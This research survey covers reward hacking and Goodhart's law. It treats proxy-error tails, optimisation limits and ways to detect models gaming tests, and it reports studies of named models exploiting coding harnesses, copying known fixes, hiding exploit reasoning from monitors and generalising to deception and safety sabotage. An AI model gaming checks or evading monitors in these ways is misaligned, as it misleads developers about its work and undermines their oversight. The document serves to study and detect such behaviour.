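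Consider a model that behaves like the base model except that it produces outputs scoring above some high threshold t with total probability c/t. However high the threshold is, these outputs add at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / p(t) )

where p(t) is the base model's chance of scoring above t. Take c = 10 and p(t) = 1/t³. With a threshold of 1,000, the average score rises by about 15 at a KL of 0.15. With a threshold of 100,000, it rises by the same amount at a KL of 0.002. If instead p(t) = e^(−t), the average rises by about 10 and the KL stays close to 10 at both thresholds.

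When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, the proxy can rise arbitrarily high while the model's KL divergence from the base model stays close to zero. The model still behaves like the base model at least 99% of the time, so the average target value hardly changes, provided the target is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them.

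Light-tailed error is harmless if it is also independent of the target. Ideal KL-penalized training multiplies an output's probability by e^(proxy/β), which is the same as

e^(target/β) · e^(error/β)

If error and target are independent, the factor e^(error/β) has no effect on how the target is distributed. The target ends up the same as if the developers had optimized it directly with the same β, so weakening the KL penalty can't lower it. The error only adds KL divergence without improving the target. This reasoning holds only if the average of e^(error/β) is finite, and with heavy-tailed error it is infinite.

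To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Pythia's scores for random strings of tokens roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret, and the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scores too highly. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Both models' scores therefore looked light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues infer from this that the errors are probably light-tailed too.

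In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to exploit a newer reward model with meaningless text. When training included a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve's, and a separate reward model's score for the same text rose and then fell. Scores for ordinary samples therefore can't rule out heavy tails among the outputs that training will reach.

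### How strictly one can select

The tail of the error distribution also matters when someone simply keeps the candidates with the highest proxy scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how this selection affects the target. In its analysis, the error is mostly independent of the target. If both follow bell curves, stricter selection keeps raising the target. If the target lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the target levels off. If the error follows a power law, the target rises and then falls back toward the average of all candidates.

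The fall can begin early even when the proxy looks excellent. Suppose the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its correlation with the proxy is 0.9, and the error's density falls as x^(−3.5). The averages are:

| Candidates kept | Average target |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.74 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.63 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: select no more strictly than the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. This limit is roughly the top half when ρ is 0.9 and the top 14% when it is 0.99. The rule is too cautious in the example above, where selecting the top tenth works best. It comes from an approximation for very small errors, and the errors at a correlation of 0.9 are too large for it.

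*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts outcomes by what happens to the target. In a *benign* case, the proxy stops being informative among the top scorers, but the target still reaches its maximum. In a *weak* case, the target stays below its maximum, and in a *strong* one it falls to its minimum. The 2024 paper used "strong" for any negative correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers, so the example in the table is strong under the older definition and weak under the newer one.

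### Whether the errors are independent

The reassuring results so far assume that error and target are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption when the two follow a joint bell curve. If the target varies more than the error, selecting on the proxy still raises the target without limit. They conclude that dependence does not change the kind of outcome when both tails are light.

That is true of joint bell curves but not of all light-tailed distributions, and the explanation example is an exception. In that example, the error is the proxy minus the quality, L − (4L − L²), or L² − 3L. When L follows a bell curve, both the error and the quality are light-tailed, yet quality falls without limit as L rises past 2. The error is −2 at L = 2, where quality peaks, and +4 at L = 4, so the proxy overrates the worst answers the most.

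An unbiased proxy can fail too. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the target follows a standard bell curve. The proxy's error averages zero at every level of the target, but it is widely spread when the target is between −1 and 1 and absent otherwise. Almost all the highest proxy scores then come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average target approaches zero as the proxy threshold rises, but it actually approaches 1, because the better of these mediocre outputs need a smaller error to pass a high threshold. The example still shows that an unbiased proxy can fail, since independent error of this kind would have let the average target rise without limit.

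El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average target value eventually falls without limit as selection on the proxy gets stricter. The proxy's error has the same mean and variance at every level of the target, but its upper tail is heavier for worse outputs.

Real reward models probably don't have independent errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the gold score start to fall under strong optimization, which light-tailed, independent error can't explain. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are dependent, because the features a reward model overrates are often ones that people dislike. They also think the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

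Developers can check for dependence by scoring a sample of outputs on both the proxy and a gold measure and putting the two on a common scale. They then group the outputs by gold score and compare the errors between groups. The spread and the largest errors matter more than the average error, especially among the worst outputs. In both counterexamples, the average error is zero in every group, so comparing averages would not reveal the dependence. A sample of ordinary outputs may not contain rare errors, so developers also need to run the check on outputs from partly optimized models.

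### Telling extremal from causal failures

When the gold score stops rising, the proxy may be rewarding a feature that never caused quality or one that helps only up to a point. Developers can find out which by adding increasing amounts of the feature to the same answers. If the feature merely accompanies quality, the first addition brings no gain. In an extremal failure, the first additions help and later ones do harm. In the explanation example, quality starts at 3, then is 4 with one added unit, 3 with two and 0 with three.

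The largest additions should be as big as the changes that training makes, or the test may stop before quality starts to fall. The edited answers also have to obey the same limits as the model's own, or the test can miss crowding out. An editor who adds explanation and leaves everything else alone will see a gain, even if a model with a word limit would have cut the evidence to make room. The test can detect only errors that come from features the developers thought to vary.

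The developers should remove a feature that doesn't cause quality from the score, because no amount of it is worth rewarding. A feature that improves quality up to a point can stay if something limits how far the optimization goes.

### Limiting the optimization

The simplest way to limit optimization is to stop early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this would help. They optimized random proxies at increasing strengths in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so stopping early would often have given up gains without preventing a fall. They also derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. In the explanation example, the right place to stop is L = 2, but developers couldn't tell that from the slope around L = 1, so they would have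 to track a gold measure.

*Quantilization* limits selection instead. The developers rank the base model's outputs by proxy score and draw at random from the top fraction q, rather than always taking the highest scorer. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base model, so a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% can cause at most ten times the base model's average harm, whatever the proxy's errors. In the explanation example, drawing from the top 1% gives an average quality of about 3.95, against 2.9 for the base model. However, quantilization can't make much use of good outputs that the base model almost never produces.

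Another option is to cap the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart because no output can score high enough to make up for being rare. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can introduce a new error when the target really is heavy-tailed. For example, capping a trading program's rewards removes its incentive to account for enormous gains or losses.

How developers cap scores also matters. Squeezing all scores into a fixed range preserves their order, so best-of-n still picks the same overrated answers. Cutting scores off at a threshold gives every answer above it the same score. With a very weak KL penalty, an ideally trained model then gives only answers above the threshold, in the same relative proportions as the base model, which is quantilization.

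Developers can also change the measure of distance. The χ² divergence (chi-squared) is

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y)² / Q(y) − 1

and it grows quickly when a few outputs become much more probable. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, the KL was 0.15, but χ² is about 100,000. Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). They trained a small language model after raising the reward to a high power, which preserves the order of the outputs but makes the tail heavy. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it generally rose and leveled off.

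The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of the Rényi penalties. Zhang and colleagues gave all the penalties the same weight, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence. Some of the extra stability may therefore come from weaker optimization.

If optimizing the proxy crowds out attributes it omits, developers can hold those attributes fixed or keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising it works if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, the system wastes no resources, and it moves slowly enough for people to keep up. Holding attributes fixed is hard because developers may not know which ones they left out.

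### What a correlation can guarantee

People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the target in ordinary behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, meaning the system's behavior before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This standard is lenient, since training that ends at L = 2.5 in the explanation example doesn't count as hacking, although the last half unit made the answers worse.

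In one case, Laidlaw and colleagues use a traffic simulator in which self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is shorter commutes. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under normal driving, but optimizing speed alone made commutes worse than before. To prevent this, they penalize the χ² divergence between *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. A small change in actions can lead to very different situations, which a penalty on actions alone may miss. Penalizing occupancy gave better true rewards than penalizing actions in every environment they tried.

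Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case exactly. Let A be the rise in the average proxy and let χ² be the divergence from the base policy. Then

rise in target ≥ r·A − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − A²)

The bound comes from splitting the target into a part that follows the proxy, with weight r, and a part unrelated to it, with weight √(1 − r²). Raising the proxy by A raises the target by r·A through the first part. The policy may also have changed more than it needed to raise the proxy, and all of this extra change, measured by √(χ² − A²), may have lowered the second part.

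A is measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy, and the rise in the target is measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The printed theorem leaves out the true reward's standard deviation, although the derivation before it includes it. If that standard deviation were 0.1, the printed version would overstate a guaranteed gain tenfold. The bound also requires the policy to avoid any situation or action that never occurs under the base policy, because the correlation doesn't cover those.

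Quantilization shows how cautious the bound is. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. Drawing from the top fraction q gives a χ² of 1/q − 1, and the gains in standard deviations of the target are:

| Outputs drawn from | Guaranteed gain | Gain if proxy and target follow a joint bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Top 20% | 0.64 | 1.26 |
| Top 10% | 0.52 | 1.58 |
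| Top 1% | −1.78 | 2.40 |

The guaranteed gain is largest when we keep around the top fifth of outputs. If we keep only the top 1%, the target might have fallen by 1.78 standard deviations or risen by 2.40, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone. With a correlation below about 0.6, no fraction guarantees a gain in this setup. A gentler reweighting, in which each output's probability rises in proportion to its proxy score, does better because χ² then equals A², the second term vanishes, and the target is sure to rise by r·A.

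The bound is positive exactly when A is greater than √(1 − r²) · √χ². That is also when a policy beats the base policy on the objective Laidlaw and colleagues use, as Liu and colleagues restate it. The same policies are therefore sure to be improvements under both methods, but the two methods rank them differently. In experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and language models, the newer method had better worst-case results and remained competitive on the true reward.

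Choosing r is a problem for both methods, since nobody can measure a proxy's correlation with a true reward they can't observe. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar. A sample of gold scores would give a direct estimate of r for the base policy. Both methods also rely on a neural network to estimate how far the policy has moved from the base policy. When that network had too little training, the policies still reached situations the base policy never did.

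The bound can be very cautious even when the value of r is correct. In the explanation example, r is 0.98. If training shifts the bell curve without changing its width, the guarantee is strongest at about L = 1.44, where quality is 3.7, and it disappears well before L = 2, where quality peaks at 4. Developers would need gold measurements at those higher levels of explanation to know that quality keeps rising until L = 2.

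## Detecting exploits of automatic checks

In coding and mathematics, developers can often use an automatic check instead of a reward model. It doesn't reward length or a confident tone, but it covers only a finite part of what the developers asked for. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and a test suite runs the program on 20 lists. A program that fails on a random 5% of lists passes all 20 tests 36% of the time. With 100 tests, that falls to 0.6%. But adding tests doesn't help against a program that stores the tests' answers, like the fake compiler in SpecBench.

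Wang and colleagues describe this as compression, because outputs of very different quality can get the same score. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, which may not express what the mathematician meant.

A coding agent can also attack the check. Code that runs alongside the tests may interfere with the comparison between its output and the correct one, or end the run early and report success. An agent with access to files or the internet may find a finished solution.

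### Hidden tests

Developers can look for exploits by running stricter tests that they never use in training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, did this throughout training. They trained open models on programming-contest problems and rewarded them for the share of tests they passed in an incomplete test harness with three known weaknesses. The stricter, or gold, measure was the share passed in a complete harness. The paper reports training seven models, though it names only six, and its most detailed experiments use a Qwen coding model with 14 billion parameters.

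The proxy pass rate climbed to 86%, while the gold pass rate peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

Average pass rates can still hide what the model is doing. In these four invented cases, the proxy pass rate is always 90%:

| What the model submits | Proxy pass rate | Gold pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs (honest learning) | 90% | 90% |
| Only exploits | 90% | 0% |
| Half correct programs, half exploits | 90% | 45% |
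| Programs that each handle about half the cases | 90% | 45% |

A model that mixes correct programs with exploits has the same average scores as one whose programs all half work. Developers need the proxy and gold test scores for each program to tell these models apart. Beigi and colleagues counted a program as an exploit if it passed at least 80% of the proxy tests and less than 10% of the gold tests. About 65% of the outputs met this definition by the end. Partly correct programs had become more common before exploits made up most of the outputs.

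Hidden tests miss exploits that produce a correct answer. If an agent repairs a bug by copying the fix that the project's programmers later published, the repair passes the hidden tests because it works. That is fine if the goal is working software, but it is not evidence of the agent's ability to repair bugs. Hidden tests also need a sound harness of their own, because if they share a weak one with the visible tests, an agent that tampers with it passes both.

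### Tasks without an honest solution

Another approach is to set a task that an honest model must fail. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by violating the specification. Evaluators therefore don't need to compare two pass rates or work out how the program got its score.

Anthropic uses impossible tasks too. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model exploited 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt warned against it. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% without the warning and 37.5% with it. On impossible tasks that involved using a graphical interface, the warning lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the warning (31.6%)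 than without it (24.0%).

The models had no other way to succeed, so these rates probably overstate how often they exploit tasks they can solve. Some passes may also be innocent, because programmers often treat a project's tests as the authority on what its code should do, and a model might resolve the contradiction the same way. Impossible tasks can also fail to reveal exploitation, because a failed attempt to cheat gets the same score as an honest failure.

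A model may also behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because models can recognize evaluations. The reduction was smaller in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

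### Planted shortcuts

A model given a planted shortcut can still solve the task honestly, so the test measures what the model does when it has a choice. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents three kinds of prediction problem, each with 50 numerical features and between 100 and 100,000 rows. The agents repeatedly revised a program to improve its score on a public test set. The researchers then scored the final program on held-out data where the shortcut didn't work.

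In one problem, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x stands for the features and b is a fixed offset for that entity. The features carry no information about b. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test set, so a program can learn each offset by averaging the entity's training values. The held-out entities are new, which makes the learned offsets useless. In another problem, the public test rows have near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answers.

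In the remaining problem, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can average more than 50% accuracy on new data. An agent can still raise its public score by trying many programs. With 100 rows, the public test set has 20. If the agent tries 20 programs that guess independently and keeps the best, that program's public score averages about 71%. With 100,000 rows, the public test set has 20,000, and the best of 20 programs averages only about 50.7%.

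Two language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. A judge from a different model family than any of the agents classified 59.5% as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the problem with shared entities, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with random labels. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of any agent, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. However, Kimi recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs, and its rate in the rest was 46.8%.

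On the two problems with numerical answers, the median gap between public and held-out error was 1.005 for runs the judges flagged and 0.012 for the rest. The judges saw the held-out scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. A large gap also doesn't mean the final program is worse than one without the exploit. A program that uses both the features and the learned offsets should predict new entities about as well as one that uses the features alone, but its public score overstates how well it predicts them.

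The basic instructions didn't say the program had to work for new entities, so learning the offsets from the training data broke no rule. A company that wants predictions about its existing customers would do the same. The high rate on this problem is therefore good evidence of gaming but weak evidence of deliberate cheating.

In half the runs, the prompt warned against shortcuts such as leaked data and overlapping entities. The judges still flagged 54.0% of these runs, compared with 60.2% of the runs without the warning. With the warning, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

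Games can offer similar opportunities to exploit a score. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid games from 2017, gives the player a visible reward and keeps a hidden score for what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the games into text for language models. In a game where a short path crosses a hazard, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 hidden points. In a game about watering tomatoes, it averaged 13.3 visible and 3.4 hidden points.

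Çağatan and Zhao also trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward. The reward rose, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering the safer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix this.

Two of the games show why scores alone can mislead. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarding square instead of completing laps, which Çağatan and Zhao call reward hacking. But this earned 9.4 points of visible reward, while a Qwen model that completed laps earned 24.1. The loop also did worse on the hidden score, so it was poor play rather than gaming. In a game about accepting interruption, the same Qwen model got a high hidden score because it mistook the interruption square for something to collect.

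Some of the other failures may also come from confusion, since the prompts didn't explain the aim of the games. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0.

### Reading transcripts

People or models can read the record of an agent's actions, and any reasoning it wrote down, to find out how it got its score. For *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, inspected runs that had suspiciously high scores or that a language model had flagged as suspicious. In one set of runs, METR found three genuine exploits by checking high scores and four by checking the model's flags. Both methods caught two of these, so there were five in total.

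If the two methods miss exploits independently, the overlap suggests there were about six exploits (3 × 4 / 2). This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the true number is higher if some exploits are hard for both methods to find. Looking for high scores also fails when many runs get full marks without using an exploit, as they do on pass-or-fail tasks.

Readers have to decide what counts as an exploit. *FrogNano* (2026) separates attempted exploits from behavior that could have changed the score. For example, an agent might weaken a test file that the grader later replaces. The attempt is evidence about the agent, but it doesn't make the score less accurate. Attempts can also be ambiguous. METR counted runs in which an agent tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, although it acknowledged that this may not be cheating.

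An agent's written reasoning helps reveal an exploit when the agent needs that reasoning to carry it out. METR (2025) found that if a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell that it was doing so. Simpler exploits may leave less evidence. Beigi and colleagues asked their model directly whether a given program could pass the proxy tests without solving the task, and how. The model's written reasoning omitted about a third of the knowledge of exploits that these questions revealed.

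A model may not describe an exploit as one. When Beigi and colleagues showed their model a fixed set of exploits at step 40 of training, its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct. By step 200, it described 74% as wrong.

Direct questions could also give early warning. Some checkpoints exploited the tests less than 5% of the time but already explained the exploits well when asked. Twenty steps later, the exploit rate had reached 37%. This result comes from one training environment with known weaknesses, so it isn't clear how well the questions would work when developers don't know what to ask about.

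*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites evidence that penalizing a model whenever a monitor finds an exploit in its reasoning can teach the model to hide the reasoning and keep exploiting. Exploits may be getting harder to find in transcripts anyway. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

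### How often current models exploit checks

A model's exploit rate can vary widely between sets of tasks. In 2025, METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually exploited the scoring in every run. The RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and their scoring was easier to exploit because o3 could read the whole scoring program. People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

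Claude Opus 4.6 shows similar variation. Its rate was 45.0% on Anthropic's impossible coding problems and 76.1% on BaitBench. Rogero reports that it tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of attempts on an early version of METR's MirrorCode tasks.

Two results for Claude Opus 4.8 are even harder to reconcile. Rogero describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, in which an auditor model judged that 63% of the successful repairs came from finding a known solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine models on 20 private tasks from three large software projects, with the internet blocked and later versions of the code removed. Nearly all the models searched for the answer anyway, especially on hard tasks, but Opus 4.8 didn't. It looked up installed packages on only one task, where doing so was a reasonable step in fixing the bug.

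Cursor's audit casts doubt on Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models have overcome the problem. Opus 4.8 may look up solutions only when they are easy to find. The two studies also used different tasks and different definitions of cheating. Gui's search counts may include some ordinary engineering, and Gui's study didn't test any GPT models.

In a test of newer models by Endor Labs, a software security company, reviewers confirmed 17 cheats by Claude Fable 5.1, 38 by Claude Opus 5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. But Astra worked in a restricted environment that blocked the easiest ways to find a finished fix, so the comparison partly reflects what each model could access.

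Exploits can also make a model's ability impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that counting exploits as successes raised the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol about tenfold, to over 270 hours. Leaving out the runs with exploits removed some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust.

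Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models exploit checks more. Cursor generally found that they do, except among GPT models, and ImpossibleBench found the same except among Claude models. SpecBench found that more capable models exploit checks less.

### Whether learned exploits spread

Models readily switch between exploits of the same check. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already exploiting its harness about 40% of the time, fixed two of the harness's three weaknesses, and continued training. Within 60 steps, 85 to 91% of the exploits used the remaining weakness, whichever one it was.

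The researchers also trained the same model on the gold measure instead. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and later to 3%. When they restored the original proxy after 80 steps, the rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time, so training on the gold measure had suppressed the exploit without removing the model's knowledge of it.

The best-known evidence that learning to exploit checks can lead to wider misbehavior is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Rogero's summary, learning to exploit coding tasks made a model much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

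The same researchers found a way to limit the spread, called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model still learns to exploit the reward, but the other misbehavior becomes less common. This suggests that the wider harm comes less from knowing an exploit than from learning to disregard what people want. However, researchers don't fully understand why the method works, and it has gaps.

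To see whether the effects spread beyond coding, Beigi and colleagues also compared how well the model could explain exploits at each checkpoint with how often it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. The first measure explained 77% of the variation in the second. But both rose during training, so they would have correlated even if neither affected the other. Beigi and colleagues answer that the knowledge of exploits appeared about 45 steps before the misaligned answers, but the same training could have caused both at different speeds. A better test would be to ask the unrelated questions after training on the gold measure, when the model rarely exploited the tests but could still explain how to.

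Other results suggest that exploitation doesn't spread to every task. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues gave five agents, including Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-ended project to improve the training of a small language model. They saw no clear cheating, even when they told the agents that funding depended on the results or set unreachable targets. These were only a few runs, but similar agents exploited most BaitBench problems. Prasad and colleagues think the project's clear instructions and strict experimental procedure helped, and that being open-ended gave the agents plenty of honest changes to try.

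## Testing a gain on new items from the same benchmark

Even without exploiting a check, a model can also score well because its training data contained the questions. Developers can look for this by testing the model on new items similar to those in the benchmark. They can use items that appeared after the training data was collected, reword existing items, or alter items so that the correct answer changes.

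The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after the training data cutoff for Claude Mythos Preview, so the model can't have memorized the solutions. Anthropic reports a score of 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the olympiad has only six problems.

Anthropic tested models on altered items from CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. The training data contained most of the benchmark's questions with their answers. Anthropic changed 100 items by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorized answers probably explain little of their performance.

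### What a drop shows

Suppose a model has memorized a share m of a benchmark's items and can solve a share a of the rest. Its score is

m + (1 − m) · a

Suppose a model has memorized the correct answers to a fraction m of the original items and answers the rest with accuracy a. It then scores m + (1 − m)a on the original items, but only a on new items of equal difficulty. If it scores 68% on the original items and 60% on the new ones, m is 0.08 / 0.40, or 20%.

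To judge a gain, developers also need the base model's scores on both the original and the new items. Suppose the trained model scores 68% on the original items and 60% on the new ones. If the base model scored 50% on both, 8 of the 18 points gained on the original items didn't carry over. If it scored 50% on the original items and 42% on the new ones, the whole gain carried over, and any memorization behind the 8-point gap happened before this training.

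These calculations fail if the new items are easier or harder than the originals. The higher scores on the altered CharXiv items suggest that the changes made them slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of memorization. Testing a model that can't have seen the originals would help measure the difference in difficulty. Small samples also make the results less precise. With 100 items and a score near 90%, the standard error is 3 points, or about 4 for the difference between two separate sets of this size.

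Some benchmarks are hard to alter without changing their difficulty. Anthropic omitted MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, from its report on Mythos Preview because many of the images were in the training data and few of the questions had variants of similar difficulty.

For a benchmark that requires searching the web, evaluators can instead remove the search tools to estimate how many answers the model has memorized. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on BrowseComp with its tools and 24.0% without tools or extended thinking, although it reached some of the answers in the 24.0% by long deduction. Anthropic considers the model's 15.1% accuracy among short responses a better upper bound on memorization.

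To create an extreme case of memorization, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, trained small models on the test questions of nine of the ten benchmarks in HELM-lite, a public test suite. One model with 69 million parameters scored 88.5% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, where the leading model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. It scored zero on OpenBookQA, the benchmark left out of its training. Guessing on OpenBookQA's multiple-choice questions would get about 25%, so the model apparently hadn't even learned to give an answer in the required form. Testing it on new MMLU questions would have shown more directly how much of its MMLU score came from memorization.

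Rewording the questions is a weaker test than using new ones. It can expose a model that has memorized the exact text, but a model that has learned a question's solution can still apply it when the wording changes. A model can also learn the solution from a reworded version of a test question in its training data, then apply it to the original.

### Equivalents in the training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training example a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. The two may share almost no wording. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, requires a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of the open model Olmo 3 contains a different program that does the same thing. The researchers call the presence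 of such duplicates in training data *soft contamination*. It can occur without anyone copying the benchmark, since programmers often write the same simple function independently.

Researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data for equivalents of benchmark test items. The data consisted of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the researchers compared these lists to find texts with similar content. A language model then judged whether the closest matches to each test item were equivalent to it. Among the 100 closest matches in each of five datasets, the search found at least one equivalent for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the contest-programming problems in CodeForces.

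Spiesberger and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some equivalents. But the judge also erred in the other direction, accepting up to 5.5% of pairs that people had labeled as non-duplicates. When an item has 100 candidates, even a 1% rate of independent errors would give it a 63% chance of at least one false match. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. The MBPP result is less vulnerable to false matches because about 40% of the sampled close matches were equivalents.

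The usual decontamination filters mainly catch near-copies, so no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalent pairs the search had found. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of those pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of such data, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or newly made equivalents of the items in one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on the original items in both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark. The accuracies, in percent, were:

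| Benchmark | Training items | Before | Half used | Half left out | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | Equivalents | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 → 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Equivalents | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 → 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
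| MBPP | Equivalents | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. A developer who had kept the second half secret would have seen no sign of a problem. But accuracy stayed flat on TrueDetective, a benchmark of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call it *shallow generalization* when a gain extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

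Similar subject matter wasn't enough to produce the gain. Olmo 3 scored between 65.3% and 68.6% on MuSR after training on the closest matches to MuSR in its own training data, none of which were equivalent to MuSR items. Improving the worked solutions raised the score further, so the model was probably learning a method for solving this kind of puzzle.

The 20-point gain is real improvement at solving MuSR puzzles, because the model solves puzzles it has never seen. But the held-out half can overstate improvement at reasoning about long texts in general, because the same narrow method works on its puzzles.

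The flat result on TrueDetective is weak evidence that the gain was narrow. Olmo 3 started at 28%, close to the 24% or so expected from guessing, so the test may have been too hard to show a moderate improvement. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, so its related benchmark, which consists of science questions, was also a poor match.

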